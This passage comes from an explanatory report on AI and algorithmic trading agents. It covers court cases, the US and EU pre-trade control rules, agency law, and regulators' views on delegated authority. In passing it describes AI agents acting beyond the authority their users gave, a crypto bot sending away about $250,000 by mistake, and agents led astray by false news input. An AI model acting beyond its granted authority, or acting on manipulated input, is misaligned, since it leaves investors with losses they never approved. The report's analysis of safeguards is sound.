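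On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update its market-making program to match. The program could no longer get prices from other exchanges and stopped placing new orders. The remaining orders ran down over the next six days. On 19 April, Quoine concluded that two borrowers could not cover their loans and began to buy ether for them. Its purchases used up the cheapest offers, then moved on to more expensive ones. By then, B2C2's trading program had too few orders to work from, so it was offering ether at its fallback price.

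B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,093 bitcoin, instead of the roughly 12 it would have received at the usual rate. The buyers did not have enough bitcoin, so their balances went negative. (There were 13 trades according to the appeal judgment and seven according to the trial judgment, but the totals are the same in both.) Quoine noticed the next day and cancelled the trades, and B2C2 sued.

The most important missing limit was a maximum price on the automatic purchases. If the exchange had refused to pay more than twice the usual rate, it would have bought nothing from B2C2. Checking prices on other exchanges would also have shown that the borrowers' losses were not real.

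B2C2's program lacked a different safeguard, one that would stop it from trading when it had too little information. This happened to favour B2C2, because it was selling and the fallback price was extremely high. If Boonen had mistakenly entered 0.004 instead of 10, the program could have sold the same ether for little more than 1 bitcoin. There was also little chance that a person would notice a problem overnight. Boonen told the Singapore International Commercial Court in *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019) that the program traded around the clock, but he and his co-founder monitored it only from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. GMT.

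The case also shows that loss caps can cause losses. The exchange's automatic purchases were meant to close a position before its losses grew. Because they relied on bad prices, they turned a loss that existed only in the calculation into a real one.

The $300 loss cap suggested earlier for the example template could do the same. Suppose the agent holds 100 shares worth $48 each, and for a moment the only bid is $30. The software calculates a loss of $1,800, which exceeds the cap, and sells at $30. To prevent this, the software should confirm the price with a second source before a forced sale and should not sell below a set minimum price. If nobody will pay the minimum, a person should decide whether to sell. In a genuine crash, however, these safeguards may leave the principal holding the shares while they fall further.

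### Why the court upheld the contracts

Quoine's first difficulty was that, under its own terms, a completed order was irreversible. Quoine had warned in a risk notice on its website that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the trial judge held that this notice was not part of the agreement. The appeal judges agreed that no term, written or implied, allowed Quoine to cancel the trades.

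Quoine also argued that the trades were void because the buyers had made a mistake. Under Singapore law, one side's mistake voids a contract only if it concerns a term of the contract, rather than the surrounding circumstances, and the other side knew of it. The court relied on an English case of 1871, in which a racehorse trainer bought new oats and then claimed he had thought they were old. The seller could enforce the sale even if he knew the trainer believed this, unless he also knew the trainer thought the contract promised old oats.

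Nobody knew about the trades when the programs made them, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted. Quoine asked them to consider what the traders would have known and agreed if they had met on a trading floor just before the deal. The trades would probably have failed this test, since hardly anyone would knowingly pay 250 times the usual rate. The Singapore Court of Appeal rejected the test as "wholly artificial", because the parties had chosen to let programs make their contracts and had not reserved a right to review the results.

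The judges asked instead whether Boonen, the programmer, wrote the program knowing, or when he should have known, that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept the price, and whether he meant to take advantage of this. The trial judge found that he did not. Boonen knew that the program would use the fallback price if the order book emptied, but he never thought it a real possibility that anyone would trade at that price. His main aim was to keep the program running, and he learned of Quoine's fault only after the trades. The judge considered the programming opportunistic but not sinister.

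Legal commentators had objected that a programmer cannot know about a mistake that someone else makes later. The court replied that the programmer need not foresee the exact mistake if he foresaw that kind of mistake and designed the program to exploit it. What he learns afterwards also counts. If Boonen had discovered Quoine's fault on 15 April and left the program running to profit from it, the result might have been different.

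Singapore courts can also set aside a contract on grounds of fairness when one side should have known of the other's mistake and behaved unconscionably. The judges found neither condition met. They rejected the claim of unjust enrichment because B2C2 had received the bitcoin under valid contracts.

Four of the five appeal judges upheld B2C2's claim for breach of contract, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020). The court overturned the trial judge's separate finding that Quoine had held the bitcoin on trust for B2C2. The trial judge had left the amount of damages to a later hearing. He had also refused to order Quoine to return the bitcoin, because its price had risen so much that returning it would have caused Quoine substantial hardship.

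A court may not undo a trade just because the price was absurd. For a principal who grants a standing authority, a maximum price in the template is much more reliable protection than a later claim of mistake.

The court's reasoning applies less clearly to a language-model agent. The court stressed that B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, so its behaviour could be traced to Boonen's choices. A language model may choose a price that no programmer ever considered. A court might look instead at the person who set the template's limits, or at whoever ran the agent, but the court did not decide this in B2C2's case. Its point about later knowledge could matter a great deal, since a principal who is notified of every trade may find it hard to claim ignorance.

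### Stopping times and unreported cases

| Case | Missing or failed bound | Time to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Flash crash | No minimum price or duration; the limit on pace rose with trading volume | The program ran for about 20 minutes until it had sold everything. The exchange's pause ended the steepest fall after about three and a half minutes |
| Knight Capital | No working count of completed trades; no cap on the firm's total position that could block orders | About 45 minutes |
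| B2C2 v Quoine | No maximum price on automatic purchases; no rule to stop trading when prices were missing | Six days from the password change to the trades. Quoine cancelled them the next day |

Power Peg had been unable to count trades for seven years before anything switched it on, which was much longer than the harmful trading lasted. Somebody could have found the fault in that time. The years without a loss were no evidence that the code was safe, because it was not running. Similarly, a template that has never lost money may contain a limit that no order has yet tested.

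These cases cannot show how often templates work, because the losses are the reason anyone investigated them. Suppose 1,000 firms trade automatically, 900 of them have a working cap on their total position, and 1% of firms in each group have a serious software fault in a given year. That makes nine firms with a cap and one without. If the cap stops trading at the nine firms within seconds, only the firm without a cap loses enough to attract a regulator's attention. Any published report would then describe that firm, although nine of the ten faults occurred at firms with a cap.

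In this example, the reports correctly suggest that a cap limits the damage, but they omit how common faults are and how many profitable orders the caps blocked at the other 891 firms that had them. A principal who reads only about disasters will tend to set limits too tight, because the reports cover the cost of missing limits but not of unnecessary refusals.

A lack of reports, like the one Wang and Saxena noted for options agents, is just as hard to interpret. An investor who loses $5,000 through an agent has little reason to publicise the loss, and a regulator may never hear of it.

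To find out how often a template works, researchers would need complete records from many accounts, including those where nothing went wrong. The example template's record would supply most of this, but the software would also have to track the price after each refusal so that researchers could estimate how much the refused orders would have made or lost.

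## What the law requires when trading is delegated

The SEC's Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to apply several of the limits found in a template. Knight Capital paid its $12 million penalty for breaking this rule. EU rules place similar duties on firms that trade by algorithm. Both sets of rules let firms choose the values of the limits. Regulators wrote them before private investors could connect a language model to a brokerage account, so it is not obvious how far they protect those investors.

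### The US market access rule

The SEC's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5* covers brokers with market access, which it defines mainly as the ability to trade as a member of an exchange or as a subscriber to an alternative trading system, a private venue that matches buyers with sellers. These brokers must check orders before they reach the market, including their customers' orders. The requirement is the same whether a person, a fixed program or a language model produced the order.

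*Risk management controls for brokers or dealers with market access* (2011), in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires the broker to set a credit or capital threshold in advance for each customer and for itself, and to reject any order that would exceed it. The threshold applies to the combined total of orders across all markets. If a customer with a $15,000 threshold sends a $10,000 order to each of two exchanges, the broker must reject the second. The broker must also reject orders that look like mistakes, because their price or size is outside set limits or because they seem to repeat an earlier order.

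The broker must keep these checks under its own direct and exclusive control, with limited exceptions. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) cover these exceptions, but they give the views of SEC staff and do not bind the Commission. According to National Law Review's summary, a broker may hand over some regulatory checks only to a customer that is itself a broker, is better placed to run them and is not trading for its own account. A private investor's strict template therefore doesn't excuse the broker from running its own checks, though the broker may use risk software from an independent supplier.

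The rule does much less to protect the investor's own savings. FINRA's *Market Access* quotes the rule's purpose as protecting the finances of the broker and other market participants, the integrity of trading and the stability of the financial system. The agent in the earlier example loses $60 a day in trading costs, but each order is small, fairly priced and paid for in cash, so it threatens none of these. The agent could empty a $15,000 account in about 250 trading days without placing an order that the broker had to reject.

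The checks may also be set for the investor's broker as a whole rather than for the individual investor. A retail broker can pass its customers' orders to another firm, which sends them to the market. If only the second firm has market access, the rule applies to that firm, whose customer is the retail broker. A threshold suitable for a broker with a million clients would be too high to restrain one client's agent.

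### The EU rules on algorithmic trading

EU law defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a program decides matters such as whether, when and at what price to place an order, with little or no human involvement. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* sets out in detail how investment firms must control such trading. The UK kept a version of the regulation when it left the EU.

Article 15, which has applied since January 2018 according to Better Regulation's *Article 15 Pre-trade controls on order entry*, requires four checks on each firm's orders:

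- price collars, which block orders outside a set range of prices
- a maximum value for each order
- a maximum volume, such as a number of shares, for each order
- a maximum number of messages, which counts changes and cancellations as well as new orders

If software reads a missing price as zero, the limit on volume still works but the limit on value does not. The message limit also covers price changes to an existing order, which the example template does not count. An agent that placed one order and changed its price every second would send more than 23,000 messages in a six-and-a-half-hour trading day, but under the template this would count as one order.

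The regulation also requires the trading system to switch itself off once a strategy has run a set number of times, and to stay off until a designated member of staff restarts it. Knight's router made about 19,000 trades per customer order, so a limit of even 1,000 repeats would have stopped it early. Firms must also count every order towards their limits as soon as they send it. If a check blocks an order that the firm still wants to place, the firm must escalate it to risk staff, who must verify it, and to a designated person, who must authorise it as a temporary exception.

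Under Article 12, the European Commission requires firms to be able to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately, on every market where they trade. It calls this "kill functionality". Firms must also know which algorithm and which trader or client each order came from, which lets them stop one faulty program without cancelling everybody's orders. Cancelling orders doesn't affect shares already bought, so the Commission separately requires firms to plan how they will manage outstanding positions in an emergency.

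| Part of the example template | US market access rule | EU regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Per-action limit | Size limit chosen by the broker | Maximum value and maximum volume |
| Number of orders | Rejection of apparent duplicates | Message limit; shutdown after repeated executions |
| Cap on holdings | Credit or capital threshold for each customer | Market and credit risk limits |
| Profit threshold | None | None |
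| Expiry | None | None |
| Withdrawal | Broker keeps control of the checks | Immediate cancellation of any or all orders |

Both sets of rules are meant to keep faulty orders out of the market, so neither contains a profit threshold or an expiry date. They leave the person who pays for a trade to decide whether it is worth making.

The EU rules apply less directly to a private investor's agent than the American rule does. A private investor is not an investment firm. The broker must apply the controls to clients with direct electronic access, who send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's membership, but most retail customers send their orders to the broker. The EU definition of algorithmic trading also excludes systems that only route orders, so a broker whose customers use their own agents could argue that it only passes on their orders and does not itself trade by algorithm.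 The exchange's own limits on price and size would still apply.

### Written authority and the end of the day

US rules on discretion protect the investor more directly, but they concern decisions made by the broker. Suppose a customer tells a broker to buy 40 shares of a named company when the price looks right. The broker needs no written authority, but under FINRA Rule 3260 the permission expires at the end of the business day unless the customer has signed and dated an instruction that extends it. Certain standing orders from institutions are exempt from this limit. If the customer instead asks the broker to buy $2,000 of something promising, the broker is choosing the share, so the written authority and supervision described earlier are required.

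Rule 3260 does not appear to apply to an outside agent, which can make the second kind of choice for 30 days or indefinitely. The rule restricts brokerage firms and their registered representatives, and the written authority has to name an individual. A language model that the customer connects is neither the firm nor its employee. According to SIFMA (2015), a trade association for securities firms, an earlier draft would have carried over an older stock exchange rule on accepting orders for a customer's account from someone other than the customer. The rule now in force has no such provision.

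Rule 3260 forbids trades that are excessive in size or frequency for the account. An agent that bought $20,000 of shares a day in a $15,000 account would turn the money over about 27 times in 20 trading days, at a cost of $1,200, or 8% of the account. A broker's employee who did this with discretionary authority would probably break the rule, but if the customer's own agent does it, nobody at the brokerage has a duty under Rule 3260 to notice.

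The answer is less clear when the broker supplies the agent. If the broker's software chooses the shares and places orders without the customer's approval, the broker may itself be exercising discretion. Robinhood's *Cortex Agreement*, which covers the company's own assistant, avoids this problem by requiring the customer to review the details and press a final button before any transaction goes through. A broker that lets customers turn off such confirmation would find it harder to argue that it isn't exercising discretion.

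### Who bears the loss

Lawyers use the word "agent" differently from computer scientists. In agency law, an agent is a person or firm that can act for a principal and owes the principal duties. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of US law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. On that view, an AI agent is a tool its user trades with, and it cannot owe the user a duty of care or pay for a mistake.

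Statutes on electronic contracts support this approach. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which almost every US state has adopted, two programs can form a contract even if no person knew of it or reviewed its terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 bars courts from refusing to enforce a contract solely because an "electronic agent" helped to make it, if the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. The Singapore judges in B2C2's case reached a similar result without such a statute.

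When the agent acts within its template, the loss almost certainly falls on the principal. For example, the agent might buy a permitted share at a permitted price, and the share might then fall. An investor who had chosen the same share personally would have no claim against anyone either.

The law is less clear when a trade falls outside the template. Agency law often protects outsiders who could not have known of a private limit. A manager with authority to spend $2,000 can bind the firm to a $3,000 purchase if the firm has led the supplier to believe that the manager may sign for it. Courts may well reason the same way about software. If a $2,000 trading limit appears only in the agent's instructions, the broker sees an order with valid credentials and no sign that anything is wrong. If the customer set the limit with the broker, and the broker's software failed to apply it, the customer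 has a much better argument that the broker disregarded an instruction. This is one reason to set limits with the broker wherever the product allows it. Another is that the model cannot change them there.

The principal also has to object quickly. Suppose an agent buys 100 shares at $48 without authority, and the principal finds out but says nothing for a week. The principal could then keep a $400 gain if the price has risen to $52, or demand $400 from the agent if it has fallen to $44. Agency law discourages waiting to see how the price moves by treating a person who knowingly keeps the benefit of an unauthorised deal as having approved it. Robinhood notifies customers after every trade, which gives them a chance to object but makes a late objection less convincing.

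When someone manipulates an agent's input, the law offers the customer a remedy mainly against the attacker, who may be impossible to find. A customer can say that an order placed by a thief with a stolen password was never theirs, but if their own agent buys because of a false news item, the order came from their tool with valid credentials. The uniform act lets individuals undo some errors, but only those they make themselves when dealing with someone else's program, such as typing 1,000 instead of 100 on a website that offers no chance to correct it. It does not cover mistakes made by their own program.

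Insurance for brokerage accounts does not cover an AI agent's unwanted purchases. Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* explains that the Securities Investor Protection Corporation replaces up to $500,000 of missing assets for each customer when a broker fails. It does not cover falling prices or bad advice, and an unwanted purchase leaves no assets missing.

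Finder also describes an error that no contract could have reversed. In February 2026, a crypto trading bot called Lobstar Wilde tried to send a stranger a small tip but instead sent its entire holdings, worth about $250,000 by the bot's own account. Its maker had told it to "make no mistakes", but a cap on each transfer, enforced by the wallet, would have kept the loss trivial.

### What customers agree to

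The customer's contract with the broker is likely to decide most disputes first. Finder compared the terms of the main American products and found that each places the risk of investment decisions on the customer.

| Product | Position in the terms |
|---|---|
| Robinhood, outside agents | Customer assumes all risk for the agent's trades |
| Public, Agents | Customer alone judges whether a strategy is suitable and verifies the instructions |
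| SoFi, Composer | Customer makes the ultimate decision on every trade |
| Coinbase for Agents | Customer takes full responsibility for trading activity |
| Coinbase Advisor | Customer takes full responsibility, although the service is a registered adviser |
| Webull, outside agents | Customer verifies orders and monitors positions; Webull accepts no liability for automated decisions |

Robinhood states that it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" outside agents. It tells customers on its help page that when an agent places orders, "all investment decisions are yours". A customer therefore counts as having decided on an order even without seeing it. According to Finder, Robinhood's support staff can compare the customer's instruction with what the agent did. This may prove that the agent departed from its instructions, but the customer still bears the loss under Robinhood's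 terms.

The Securities Exchange Act limits such terms by voiding any provision that binds a person to waive compliance with the Act or the rules made under it, so a broker cannot use a customer agreement to escape the market access rule. But a breach of that rule does not automatically entitle the customer to compensation, and the agent may lose money even if the broker complies fully.

### What supervisors have said

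In the United States, supervisors have mostly described risks and pointed to existing duties. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) covers AI agents, and FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* repeats some of the report's concerns, including that an agent may act without human approval or beyond the authority its user gave it or meant to give it, and that its reasoning may be hard to trace. The difference between the authority given and the authority intended matters for templates, because a pre-trade check can detect only a breach of the limits actually set.

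FINRA's general position is that firms' supervisory obligations "don't change because of AI". Its chief information officer, Steve Randich, said this at a Bloomberg conference in New York, according to IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*. He also wanted firms to have people accountable for AI processes, and expected this accountability to matter more as systems become more autonomous.

Members of Congress have asked whether that position covers agents that customers bring themselves. On 23 June 2026, Foster and Sherman (2026), with other Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee, sent the SEC 13 questions, including whether an investor's use of an outside agent alters or removes any of the broker's duties, and when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or adviser. They also asked whether the SEC has required or recommended safeguards such as funding limits,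 position limits, order-size limits and transaction records. Together, these safeguards come close to the example template.

The lawmakers wanted answers by 31 July, but Finder found no report of a public reply when it wrote in August. Their letter asks the SEC to reconsider a 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in investment software, which the SEC had already withdrawn. *SEC Official Tells Advisers Not To Wait For AI Guidance* (Jarvis, 2026) reports that in October the director of the SEC division that oversees investment advisers told them not to "wait for regulators to hold your hands" and said that guidance might come too late. Advisers have to manage an account in the client's interest, so they can follow this advice by supervising their own tools, but it is less useful to an investor whose broker disclaims supervision.

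British authorities have addressed customers' own agents more directly. A review commissioned by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, expects AI to "execute decisions within agreed parameters", according to the FCA's summary. Sheldon Mills, who led the review, said the regulator's central challenge is to balance enabling delegation with managing autonomy, Banking Dive reports. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the FCA promised to work on a framework for agents' identity, delegated authority and accountability, and to extend its incident reporting to serious AI failures and near misses.

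The FCA then published guidance, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), on 24 November. According to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, firms should work out how to tell that they are dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent is allowed to do, and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. They should also consider what liabilities they take on by accepting an agent's instructions. A firm that followed this advice would need something like a template on file to say what the agent was allowed to do.

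A regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible even if another company supplies the AI. The FCA expects firms to show that they understand how autonomous their systems are and can control the risks "in real time and in stress situations", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms*. The FCA may also regulate developers. CNA's *AI agents could trigger financial regulation for tech firms, UK watchdog says* reports that calling a business a technology provider does not exempt it if its product gives regulated advice or makes payments. But in the same guidance, the FCA tells consumers to check what protections they have, "if any", so it evidently does not assume that every agent comes with some.

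### Whether the existing duties are enough

Those who think the present rules suffice point out that the broker must check every order it sends to the market, whether a person or software wrote it. If the broker recommends a trade or exercises discretion, its duties to the customer apply as well. If it does neither, the customer is in the same position as anyone who trades alone, and the law has long allowed people to lose money doing so. They argue that a duty to supervise every customer's software would be expensive and might lead brokers to ban it. Some customers would then give an agent their password, which would be worse. The FCA's chief executive also told MPs in October that his priority was to use his existing powers, though Legal 500 reports that he thought the boundary of regulation might eventually need to move.

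Hall (2026) takes the opposing view in *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, arguing that securities law often presupposes an identifiable human who made a decision, formed an intention and stayed in control. When an outside agent trades, there may be no such person, because the investor may not have seen the trade, the developer did not choose it, and the broker neither selected nor supervised the software that chose it.

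| Who chooses the trade | Pre-trade checks for the market's protection | Broker's supervision of discretion | Broker's duty to consider the customer's interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broker's employee, with written authority | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Investor alone | Yes | No | Only if the broker makes a recommendation |
| Agent the investor has connected | Yes | Apparently not | Only if the broker makes a recommendation |

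In this comparison, an investor who uses an agent has given up the trading decisions, much as a discretionary broker's customer does, but has the same legal protection as someone who trades alone. This supports the claim that there is a gap in investor protection, but not that there is one in the protection of exchanges from faulty orders. The strongest reply is that the investor chose the arrangement and can end it. That reply is more persuasive for an investor who understands the worst-case loss than for one who pressed "connect" and wrote two sentences of instructions.

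Regulators could close the gap by requiring brokers to let customers set a limit on order size, a loss cap and an expiry date, and to enforce those settings outside the model. Brokers would not have to judge whether each trade is wise. They already run pre-trade checks, so limits on orders should add little cost, although a loss cap also needs reliable prices and a decision about forced sales. A broker that failed to apply a customer's limit would find it harder to blame the customer for the trade. The customer would still bear the losses from bad trades within the limits.
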